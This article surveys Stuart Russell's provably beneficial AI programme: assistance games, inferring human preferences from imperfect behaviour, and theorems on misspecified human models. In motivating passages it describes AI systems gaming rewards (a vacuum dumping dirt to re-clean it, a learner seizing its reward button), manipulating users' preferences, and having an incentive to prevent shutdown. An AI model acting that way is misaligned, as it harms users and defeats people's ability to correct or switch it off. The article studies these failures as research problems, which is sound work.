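# Open problems for provably beneficial AI: learning human objectives and deferring to them

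## Assistance games and the claim of provable benefit

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have pursued since the mid-2010s. It aims to build machines that pursue what people want even though nobody has managed to write down what that is. Such a machine starts out unsure of the objective, treats people's behaviour as evidence about it, and often does better by asking or waiting than by acting immediately. The programme's mathematical core is a two-player game between a person and a machine, which Russell now calls an assistance game. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

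"Provably" refers to theorems about this game, which hold for idealised people and a machine whose starting assumptions are correct. Researchers have solved only small examples exactly. Most of the programme's open problems come from dropping one of these conditions.

### The objection to fixed objectives

Most AI research follows what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises a quantity such as travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. This works for chess, where anyone can state the objective in a line. Russell argues that outside such settings people almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine does more damage with a wrong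 objective.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an example from Russell's textbook in which a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2022) gives a higher-stakes example, in which algorithms that select social media content to maximise clicks can raise their score by making users more predictable, whatever those users would have preferred to see. More generally, a machine with almost any fixed goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

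Russell traces the trouble to a definition. People count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers carried the definition over to machines, with "their" now meaning the machine's. Russell would have them build machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in us, so the machine will be uncertain about them. The book *Human Compatible* (2019) condensed this into three principles:

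1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

By "preferences", Russell means a person's ranking of gambles over complete futures, which includes everything the person cares about and how they feel about risk. "Behaviour" is just as broad and includes commands, requests, inaction and the artefacts people leave behind. In his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell therefore treats an order to fetch coffee as evidence about the person's preferences rather than as the machine's goal. The machine should infer that coffee is probably worth more to this person than it had supposed, other things being equal, and that it should leave the rest of the world much as it found it.

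When a person trains an ordinary reinforcement learning system by pressing a reward button, the button's signal is the reward, so a clever enough system does best by seizing the button. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) instead treats each press as information about what the person values. A machine that tampers with the button then only corrupts its own evidence about those values.

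In many decision problems, uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to what a machine should do. If no further evidence can arrive, a machine that is unsure between several objectives should act on their average, which is equivalent to the standard model with that average as the fixed objective. The equivalence fails once the machine can learn more about the objective while it is running, because it may then do better to ask first or leave an option open. The assistance game is designed to model this difference.

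### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game for one person, H, and one machine, R (the assistant). It has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible objectives, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that scores each step for a person whose objective is θ;
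- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities over first states and objectives;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a state and a reward parameter θ drawn from the prior. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both the person and the assistant see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, and nobody has to add either as a separate goal. The optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected total of discounted reward.

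Both players also know the prior, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that it lets either player compute what the assistant believes after any sequence of moves, so the person can choose actions based on what the assistant will infer from them. Real users cannot work out a machine's beliefs in this way.

In a note to the 2017 essay, Russell argues that a person can "know" θ without being able to type it in. He says people know their objectives the way they know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut", which they act on reliably but could not write down as a rule.

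The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998, has only half of this structure. An IRL algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the objective that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in IRL as a way to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches its owner every morning and adopts the inferred objective ends up with the goal of getting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximise the person's reward, which IRL is used to estimate. The second fault is more serious. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if unobserved, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would show where the spare beans are and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. In the terms of later work, IRL assumes *literal* behaviour, while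 a person training an assistant has reason to be *pedagogic*.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper proves the point with a toy example that Russell has used in talks since. A person values p paperclips and s staples at θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant, which starts with a uniform prior on θ, sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

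Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. For a person working alone, two staples are worth 1.02, one of each is worth 1.00 and two paperclips are worth 0.98, so two staples is the best choice. With an assistant, one of each is better. If the person makes two staples, the assistant concludes that θ is somewhere below a half, acts on the average of that range, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the assistant concludes that the two goods matter about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1.00 + 50.00 = 51.00. Making one of each loses 0.02 in the first round but raises the total by 4.08.

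How near to a half must θ be for this to pay? One of each always leads to a total of 51, whatever θ is, because 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). The mixed choice is at least as good when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), that is, θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, making one of each is at least as good as making two paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554. A person who understands how the assistant will respond therefore makes one of each when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, while a person who ignores the assistant does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The assistant's responses remain correct when the person acts this way. A mixed choice now indicates only that θ is in this range, but the average is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still the best response. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, and the person's policy in the best pair is not the expert demonstration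 that IRL assumes.

The example shows that literal behaviour can be suboptimal but gives little idea of how much this matters. Averaged over the uniform prior, the literal person and the assistant earn 69, and pedagogic behaviour adds only about 0.27, since most values of θ are nowhere near the middle. Learning from the person's first move brings a far larger gain. Without that move, the assistant would make 50 of each and contribute 50, and observing it raises the assistant's average contribution to 67.5.

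### Allowing for error

The person in the example never slips. Real people do, and the assistant needs a *human model*, an assumption about how someone with a given objective behaves. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with objective θ can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For the person with θ = 0.49 working alone, the three options are almost equally likely when β = 1, at about 34%, 33% and 33%. When β = 100, the person makes two staples 87% of the time, one of each 12% and two paperclips 2%. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to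 infer θ from the person's action, multiplying its prior on each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have taken the same action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching with a noisy model of this kind. In their experiment, a simulated person moved around a grid whose cells carried different rewards. The assistant inferred the rewards from the path and then had to collect them from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly drawn objectives, the assistant had clearly lower regret (reward lost by not knowing θ) after seeing paths that a program had chosen to be instructive than after seeing paths that simply collected the most reward. In the case they illustrate, the path that collected the most reward ran straight to the richest spot and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about the rest of the grid, while the instructive path visited both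 rich areas.

Regret was lowest when the assistant expected a moderately noisy teacher. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it. If the assistant expects perfect behaviour, many different objectives predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show which one is right. However, the teacher was a program rather than a person, and it was built around the assistant's method of inference. Human users cannot be expected to tailor their behaviour to that method.

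### What "provably" means

In the conference slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) proposed defining a formal problem F, assuming that the machine solves F arbitrarily well, and proving that the person is better off with the machine than without it. The next step is to make the theory gradually more realistic. The assistance game is the leading candidate for F.

The proof is about an ideal solution to a mathematical problem, whereas chip makers verify an actual design against an exact specification before production. Nobody has verified a running assistant in this way, and it is hard to see what the specification would be, since it would have to contain the user's preferences. Russell acknowledges this gap in the 2017 essay, which offers designs that are provably beneficial "at least in simple cases" and under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

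The central result is that an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value to the person: on average, having it around does no harm. A simple version takes only a few lines to prove. Let the assistant's actions include doing nothing, and let the prior be correct. One of the available pairs of policies is then "the person carries on as if alone, and the assistant does nothing". The best pair is the best of all pairs, so its expected reward is at least as high as the person would have had alone. (A companion result, on why an uncertain machine would let a person switch it off, needs a fuller treatment of its own.)

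Russell states the general result in both 2022 essays, subject to "certain assumptions about the support and bias" of the assistant's prior, which he does not specify. He credits the result to the 2016 paper, although the three theorems in that paper's main text concern other things. The stationery example illustrates both conditions. *Support* is the set of objectives to which the prior gives any probability. If a person finds every surplus item a nuisance worth −1, no θ between 0 and 1 describes them, so nothing they do can teach the assistant their true objective, and it adds 90 or 100 unwanted items. *Bias* is a skew in the probabilities. If nearly all the prior's weight is close to θ = 0.5, even someone who cares only for staples, and makes two of them, gets 50 of each item from the assistant instead of the 90 staples they would have preferred. That assistant still helps, but much less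 than it could. The simple proof concerns an average over the prior, so particular people could still have been better off without the assistant.

In later slides Russell concluded, "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" In the standard model, greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous, whereas in an assistance game it should make the assistant more useful. But this follows only if F is the right problem, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true θ to find, and the assistant is still optimising against a fixed, if more elaborate, model of human preferences. Russell's "cat" and "cut" reply does not answer this objection, because it assumes that people have a θ and explains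 why they cannot state it. He can appeal to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising some utility function. But whether people satisfy those conditions is an empirical question, and Russell's own list of human failings suggests that they often don't.

Researchers are still working on the step "towards reality". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game structured like the stationery example, in which the person acts on private information and the assistant responds. It gives efficient algorithms that let the two sides learn near-optimal policies separately, with no central planner. However, the person must also follow an algorithm, which people don't usually do when they use software.

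### The programme and current practice

The companies behind today's leading models do not train them by solving assistance games. They train a network to predict text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable answers and partly on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). RLHF uses human judgements as evidence about what people want, but it usually turns the ratings into a score and trains the network to raise that score. This is closer to the standard model than to a machine that tracks its uncertainty about what the person it is helping wants. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists assistance games as one research agenda in AI safety, and their largest software demonstration so far, AssistanceZero, is a research system.

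Russell returned to the contrast in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just called off the model's release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he now regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it has led people to think that the only solution is a machine that matches us perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also called for compulsory government certification of models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft.

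The remarks are mostly not a retreat, though the headline makes them sound like one. The 2017 essay already acknowledged that the machine might never become certain of human values, and the second principle is there so that the machine can be useful without that certainty. The remarks do rule out reading "provably beneficial" as a promise of perfect agreement between machine and person.

### Russell's lists of unsolved problems

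Russell has published several lists of open problems, and they have grown longer. His 2017 workshop slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), include basic questions such as what an instruction is. They also list the need for safety margins when the machine is unaware of some dimension of what people value, which is the support condition as an engineering problem. The 2019 slides call for more theory, a start on practical work with "assistants, robots, cars", and an effort at "inverting human cognition", meaning working back from what people do to what they want. *If We Succeed* adds the task of rebuilding every area of the field, including search, planning, game playing and reinforcement learning, without assuming a known objective.

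Every list of open problems includes the question of how a machine whose actions affect many people should weigh their preferences against one another. Russell doubts that all preferences deserve weight. In the 2017 essay, he asks whether something like Kant's categorical imperative could filter out the evil ones, since nobody would obtain much reward if everyone placed no value on others' well-being. By 2019 he proposed more bluntly that machines give zero weight to any preference for other people's suffering, and treat pride and envy the same way.

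The 2022 essays discuss changing preferences at greater length. One open question is whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. Another is how to stop it from nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Russell expects problems with adoption even if all of this is solved. Someone could deliberately deploy an unsafe design, and he does not find the record on malware reassuring. A society with safe machines might also let them run everything and slowly lose the ability to manage for itself.

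The difficulty he raises most persistently is that human actions are the machine's main evidence of what people want, and people are forgetful, short-sighted and bad at hard problems. If a chess player loses after making a move that led to a forced defeat, a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose.

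## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

When two people play chess, Russell remarks in the 2017 essay, one of them usually loses, "but not on purpose". Spectators assume the loser made a mistake, but the same moves could also have come from a player who lost deliberately, or from one who didn't care about the result and moved pieces out of habit. A machine built to help this player has to choose between these explanations, because the right help depends on which one is true.

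In *If We Succeed*, Russell answers that the machine must take account of how people think. They have limited foresight, and they break large tasks into smaller ones. Someone writing an essay decides to "write the introduction" and only later chooses the words, without ever comparing all possible sequences of words. A machine that took this into account would attribute the blunder to limited foresight. But if it can learn how people think only from more human behaviour, it again faces the problem of telling what they want from the mistakes they make.

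### Any objective fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the objective and p is the "planner", the decision procedure, including any biases, that turns an objective into behaviour. The person's policy π specifies what they do in every state, and a pair fits the person if p(R) = π. The theorem assumes the most favourable case, in which the machine already knows π perfectly and can predict everything the person will do.

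Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every objective R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores the objective and always produces π. Perfect prediction therefore rules out no objective at all. Among the pairs that fit any person whatever are these:

- a planner that produces π regardless, with an objective that gives everything zero (the player who moves out of habit);
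- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with an objective that pays 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else (the player who wanted to make precisely those moves);
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that objective.

The same trick with minus signs works on the correct pair. Let −p be the planner that does for any objective what p would do for its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). So a player who wants to lose, but pursues that goal perversely enough, makes exactly the same moves in every game as a fallible player who wants to win. Asking them what they want doesn't help, because answers are behaviour too, and the perverse player will also say "I want to win".

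If a machine considers these two players equally likely, every action has an expected reward of zero, and the machine has no basis for choosing one action over another. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large the machine's regret could be. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some objective that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

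### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same preference does not pick out the intended pair when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

Any fitting pair can be turned into π by applying p to R, which takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than π. The pairs in the list above consist of π plus a few lines, so their length is within a small constant of the minimum. The mirror-image pair (−p, −R) is within a small constant of the length of (p, R), because it adds only two minus signs. Both results assume a programming language in which these operations are short. One could design a language in which the intended pair is a single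 character, but the designer would already need to know which pair is the intended one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this but do not prove it. A description of someone's real planner has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists tested the Allais paradox, a standard puzzle about choice under risk, participants differed over which answer was rational, and some switched after hearing an argument. All this makes the conjecture plausible. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it would be only a few bits longer than the intended pair.

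*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, points out that more data cannot change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless in physics, where either theory can be used to make predictions. But an assistant has to act on the objective, and R and −R call for opposite actions.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument about the limits of any archive of passive observations, however long. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same archive but differ in which action the person would prefer. A procedure that reads only the archive has the same chance of picking each action in both worlds, and those two chances add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Interventions would help. So would statements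 of preference or a restriction on which worlds are possible, but only if the statements are reliable and the restriction is justified.

### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. These assumptions, which the paper calls normative, concern which objectives are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The practical question is how little a system can assume and still infer what people want.

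Using the wrong model of people's mistakes matters surprisingly little in one respect. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an assistant that uses the Boltzmann model to interpret a person who does not follow it. Suppose the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. Then, with unlimited data from a fixed and correctly understood environment, the assistant still infers an objective with the same optimal policies as the true one. The assumption that people take the best actions most often is weak, but it rules out the perverse player, who does the worst thing most often.

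The assumption also fails in the cases that worry Russell. In a hard chess position, most amateurs may well choose the losing move more often than the one that would save the game. If so, their errors do not average out, and an assistant that watched more of these games would become more confident in the wrong conclusion that the players want to lose.

Another possible solution is to use evidence besides behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he held that hand. Alice calls. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that she is probably behind. Both explanations fit the same action and make her rational, but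 they give her opposite objectives. If Alice were a program, researchers could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are above or below a half. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no such labels.

Russell relies on psychology to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. An ambitious version would derive the human planner from the idea that brains make the best use of limited computation, which would make many biases sensible in the environment where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it would treat what evolution selected for as what we want. Narrower efforts model one failing at a time, as *More Than Irrational* (2025) does with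 imperfect memory. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers already know, and learning from those examples how to infer rewards from behaviour. This still depends on a normative assumption, because someone must know the rewards in the training tasks, and it works only if people err in the same way on other tasks.

### Ambiguity without mistakes

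Even if people never erred, their choices would show which option they thought best but not by how much. Mistakes help because, under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options equals β times the difference in their values. How often someone picks the worse option therefore shows how strongly they prefer the better one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous with unlimited data. Russell is one of the co-authors. Even when the assistant knows β and the environment, Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves room for two kinds of change to the reward function:

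- *Potential shaping* moves reward earlier or later along a path. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, and the additions cancel out along the way.
- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

To illustrate the latter, suppose a commuter could walk, which is worth 3, but usually takes a bus that is late half the time. Perhaps a punctual bus is worth 10 to them and a late one −2, or perhaps the values are reversed because they like having time to read at the stop. Both objectives give the bus an average value of 4, so both predict the same behaviour every day. If the company then fixes its timetable so that the bus is always on time, the commuter should take it under the first objective, where it is worth 10, but walk under the second, where it is worth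 −2.

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for when such ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a person with objective R would produce, and g(R) whatever the assistant wants to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two objectives with the same f also have the same g. The bus example passes this test as long as the timetable stays the same. More generally, potential shaping and S′-redistribution never change the ranking of policies in the environment where the assistant made its observations. But Skalse and Abate note that no standard human model can guarantee the right optimal policies after a change in the environment's dynamics or in the discount factor, even if the model is correct. Watching a rational person in many different environments removes this ambiguity, but not the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the perverse player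 is perverse in every environment.

Economists have known a version of the problem since the 1990s, and they usually count the person's beliefs among the unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the number of unknowns with the number of values that behaviour reveals. A problem with ten states and three actions has 321 unknowns by its formula, covering the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics (how the world responds to actions). Complete knowledge of the policy provides 20 numbers. Researchers can get a unique answer by fixing the discount factor and the dynamics from other sources and imposing one more restriction on the rewards in each state.

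*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) addresses the case where nobody knows what the person believed. It describes the whole set of preferences that could explain a pattern of choices under some beliefs and some information, but that set may be large. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gets further by assuming that people err because attention is costly. In its benchmark case, an analyst can recover the cost of attention and one part of the utility function even if the person's beliefs are wrong and the analyst does not know them. The analyst can recover the rest of the utility function only partially, unless they know something about those beliefs. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because an assumption about where errors come from is a normative assumption in their sense, and the result shows how much an analyst can learn by making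 a good one.

### One mistake and the wrong β

If an assistant settles on a somewhat wrong model of human behaviour, its calculations may not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the inferred reward is still well defined under a wrong model, but it may not be the person's own.

The simplest error is in β, the person's reliability. Take two options, A and B, and two objectives that the assistant considers equally likely. One values A above B by 1, and the other values B above A by 1. The person really prefers A but picks B by mistake. The Boltzmann model gives such a mistake a probability of 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.27 for β = 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the true objective falls from 0.5 to

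0.5 × 0.27 / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 0.27.

That is a reasonable response to one piece of misleading evidence. Suppose the person's β is still 1 but the assistant assumes it is 5. The assistant then expects this kind of mistake less than once in a hundred choices, since 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.007, and the probability it assigns to the true objective drops to 0.007.

The assistant can recover from a wrong β by observing more choices. Each choice shifts the log odds by the assumed β in one direction or the other, so whatever β the assistant assumes, it favours the option the person has picked more often. The person picks A 73% of the time, so in the long run the assistant favours A. Before then, a wrong β affects how confident the assistant is. After three choices, there is an 18% chance that the person has picked B at least twice. In that case, an assistant with the correct β gives the wrong objective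 a probability of at least 73%, and one that assumes β = 5 gives it at least 99.3%.

The assistant's confidence determines whether it asks before acting. Suppose the person loses 0.1 when the assistant asks a question and 1 when it acts on the wrong objective. After a single choice, the assistant with the correct β expects a loss of 0.27 from acting on its best guess, so it should ask. The overconfident assistant expects a loss of 0.007, so it acts without asking and will be wrong 27% of the time.

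Skalse and Abate prove in general that, with unlimited data, an assistant that uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still infers an objective that ranks all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies the loss from a wrong β in a closely related model of noisy behaviour. In that model, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, within limits, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to a quarter. The result excludes people who never err, because it relies on the noise to identify the reward.

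### Errors that more data cannot repair

β is the exception. Skalse and Abate show that no other departure from the Boltzmann model is safe if the assistant needs the full ranking of policies, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same characterisation in a longer treatment. A model that assumes perfect rationality cannot tolerate any error at all. For the discount factor and the environment's dynamics, even the more modest goal of getting the optimal policies right is out of reach unless the assistant has the exact values. In 2022 Skalse and Abate still supposed that small errors in these two would presumably do only small damage.

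Skalse and Abate changed their minds two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Their Theorem 4 covers any model that potential shaping leaves unaffected, including perfect rationality and the Boltzmann model, in any environment where actions make some difference. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred objective and the true one. Theorem 5 gives the same conclusion for any error in the dynamics. Almost all pairs of objectives are about 0.5 apart, so the worst case is no better than picking an objective at random.

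In their illustration of Theorem 4, a person can reach a destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Let the direct route be worth 10, and compare two objectives that differ in how they reward the two legs of the detour:

| Reward on the two legs of the detour | Value of the detour at γ = 0.90 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 12 | 10.80 | 10.68 |
| −900, then 1,012 | 10.80 | 0.68 |

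An assistant that assumes γ = 0.90 cannot tell these objectives apart, because the detour is worth 10.80 under both. But for a person whose γ is 0.89, the detour is better under one objective and the direct route is better under the other. If the two large numbers were larger, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so estimating γ to within 0.01 would be a good result.

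The dynamics example is a grid with a slippery floor. A person who steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One objective gives a reward of 1 for any move right and −1 for any move left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both objectives, a step right earns an average reward of 1. But if the assistant wrongly believes the floor is dry, or later has to act on a dry one, it would step right under the first objective and left under the second.

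Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 is perhaps the least alarming result here, though it sounds the most alarming. It shows that in every model where a small change in the objective makes a small change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small deviations in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred objective. This happens because a person who cares very slightly about something behaves almost exactly like a person who cares very slightly about its opposite. If this affected only people with weak preferences, a mistake would do little harm. But someone who cares a great deal and finds the task hard could show the same nearly random behaviour, and for them the reversal would matter.

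### Do small errors matter in practice?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model of human behaviour and any dataset, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state. Each action in the dataset is the most likely one for this person to take. Yet the squared error in the inferred objective is more than half the largest possible squared difference between any two candidate objectives. The construction puts the person's bias at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is not how human biases work.

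They then prove a guarantee under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. A constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. If it holds for both the true and the assumed policy, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies.

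The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the states the person visits. The guarantee means that better human models should lead to better inferences. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of particular biases, and the bound grows only linearly with an error in the discount factor. But the bounds are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9, while the divergence between a person who always makes the same choice and a model that picks among the five actions at random is only 1.6.

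A small error in the discount factor can be harmless here and ruinous in Skalse and Abate's theorem because the assistant considers different sets of objectives in the two analyses. Hong and colleagues assume that one objective fits the data best. They also assume strong log-concavity, which by itself excludes pairs like the two detours, since behaviour would be the same at every point between them. Skalse and Abate criticise both assumptions. They also criticise the use of squared distance between parameters, because two objectives can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They accept that their analysis is worst-case and that a restricted set of objectives might avoid some of their results, provided that the set still contains the true one.

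The experiments support Hong and colleagues within a narrow range. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. They also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate these players, the error in the inferred objective shrank, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake. But the assistant had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. A single unknown like this leaves little room for the rival objectives that the negative theorems rely on, and one number can't represent a person's preferences about anything more complicated.

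## More realistic models of human choice

The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as random and independent of the others. But the Lunar Lander players kept making the same mistake because they misjudged gravity, and much human error is probably similar. Researchers have tried to include such errors in the human model, either by specifying particular biases or by learning them from examples. Most of the tests use simulated people because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, researchers can't score an inference without knowing what the person really wanted. With real people, they could find that out only by interpreting behaviour or answers, which is the problem they set out to solve.

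### Biases written in by hand

Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain it by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so $100 now is better. But 30 days beforehand, the $100 is worth about $3.23 (100/31) and the $110 about $3.44 (110/32), so waiting is better. People who discount like this make plans that they later abandon. A "naive" planner such as Alice does not foresee this, while a "sophisticated" planner does and takes a longer route to the café that avoids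 the shop.

The program by Evans and colleagues takes in a map and the paths someone walked. It goes through many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, impatience, noise and type of planner, calculates how probable each combination would make the observed paths, and then applies Bayes' rule. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two outings and reached the café on the third by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

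Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% chose the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error is 7 points and the result could be an even split. In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations of a single walk, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest. But Alice is fictional, so these experiments measure how well the program agrees with common sense rather than how accurately it identifies anyone's preferences.

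*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models what people notice. It assumes that a driver tracks only some of the objects on the road and drives as if the others were not there. Which objects the driver tracks depends on how useful each one is for planning, how much effort it takes to track, and habit. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may habitually ignore ice. The method looks for the habits that make the observed driving most probable, summing the probabilities over every set of objects the driver might have been tracking.

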